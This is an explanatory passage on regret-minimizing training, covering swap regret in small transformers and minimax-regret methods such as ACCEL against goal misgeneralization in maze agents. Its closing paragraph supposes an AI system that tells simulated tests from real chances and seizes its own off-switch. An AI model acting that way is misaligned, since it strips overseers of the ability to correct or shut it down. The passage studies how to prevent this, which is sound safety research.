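Park and colleagues also prove that training a very simple transformer, with a single layer, to minimize regret directly can produce a known low-regret algorithm. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends this result to swap regret, which compares the learner with a competitor that may replace every use of one action with another. If all the players in a game have low swap regret, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player can gain by replacing one action with another.

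### Training against the wrong goal

A network can also be trained for low regret to try to keep it from learning the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse in a simulated maze gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, it would then skillfully pursue the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralization.

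Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that ordinary training allows goal misgeneralization. Suppose an agent is trained to find cheese in mazes, the cheese is in the corner in 99 percent of them, and scores lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score may therefore produce this policy, which could fail in every maze after deployment.

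Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy with the lowest regret in its worst maze. An opponent chooses mazes where the current policy has high regret, so a mouse that ignores the cheese soon meets many mazes with the cheese elsewhere. If the policy can see the whole maze, the best policy has zero regret in every maze. A policy within 0.01 of this optimum has an expected regret of at most 0.01 in every maze, and so also on average over any mixture of mazes. This bound holds whatever the policy's internal goals are, so the indirect argument works for this problem, provided that training finds such a policy.

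Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how close current methods come. Besides the corner task, they used a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish and one where the mouse collected keys to open chests. In the keys task, training mazes usually had few keys and many chests, while test mazes had many keys and few chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for themselves would waste time collecting them. They also varied the share of training mazes that revealed the difference between the two goals, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

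With ordinary training on random mazes, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks unless around 10 percent of the mazes were revealing. In the dish task, 1 percent was enough. Minimax-regret methods usually needed fewer revealing mazes, and all of them succeeded at 1 percent in the corner task. The most successful method, ACCEL, saved high-regret mazes and made altered copies of them. When ACCEL was given the best possible score in each maze, its agents learned the right goal in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing mazes tested.

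In practice, the best possible score is usually unknown, so the more realistic version of ACCEL estimated regret as the gap between the policy's highest score so far in each maze and its current score there. If the best possible score is 1 but the policy has never scored above 0.2, a current score of 0.2 gives an estimated regret of zero, although the true regret is 0.8. In the key task, where high scores in the revealing mazes were hard to reach by chance, this version did worse than ordinary training.

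When training contained no revealing mazes, the opponent needed a way to create them. ACCEL could succeed if its alterations could separate the two goals, for example by moving the cheese.

*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It aims to limit a model's highest loss on any of several sources of training data, but does not test whether the model has learned the wrong goal.

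The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumes that the opponent can produce every relevant situation and that the reward is correct in all of them. To use it to prevent a system from seizing its off-switch, developers would have to simulate situations in which the system could seize the switch, and give it a low score whenever it did. The system would also have to be unable to distinguish the simulations from real opportunities. Otherwise, the system could have zero regret in every simulated situation and still seize the switch in a real one.
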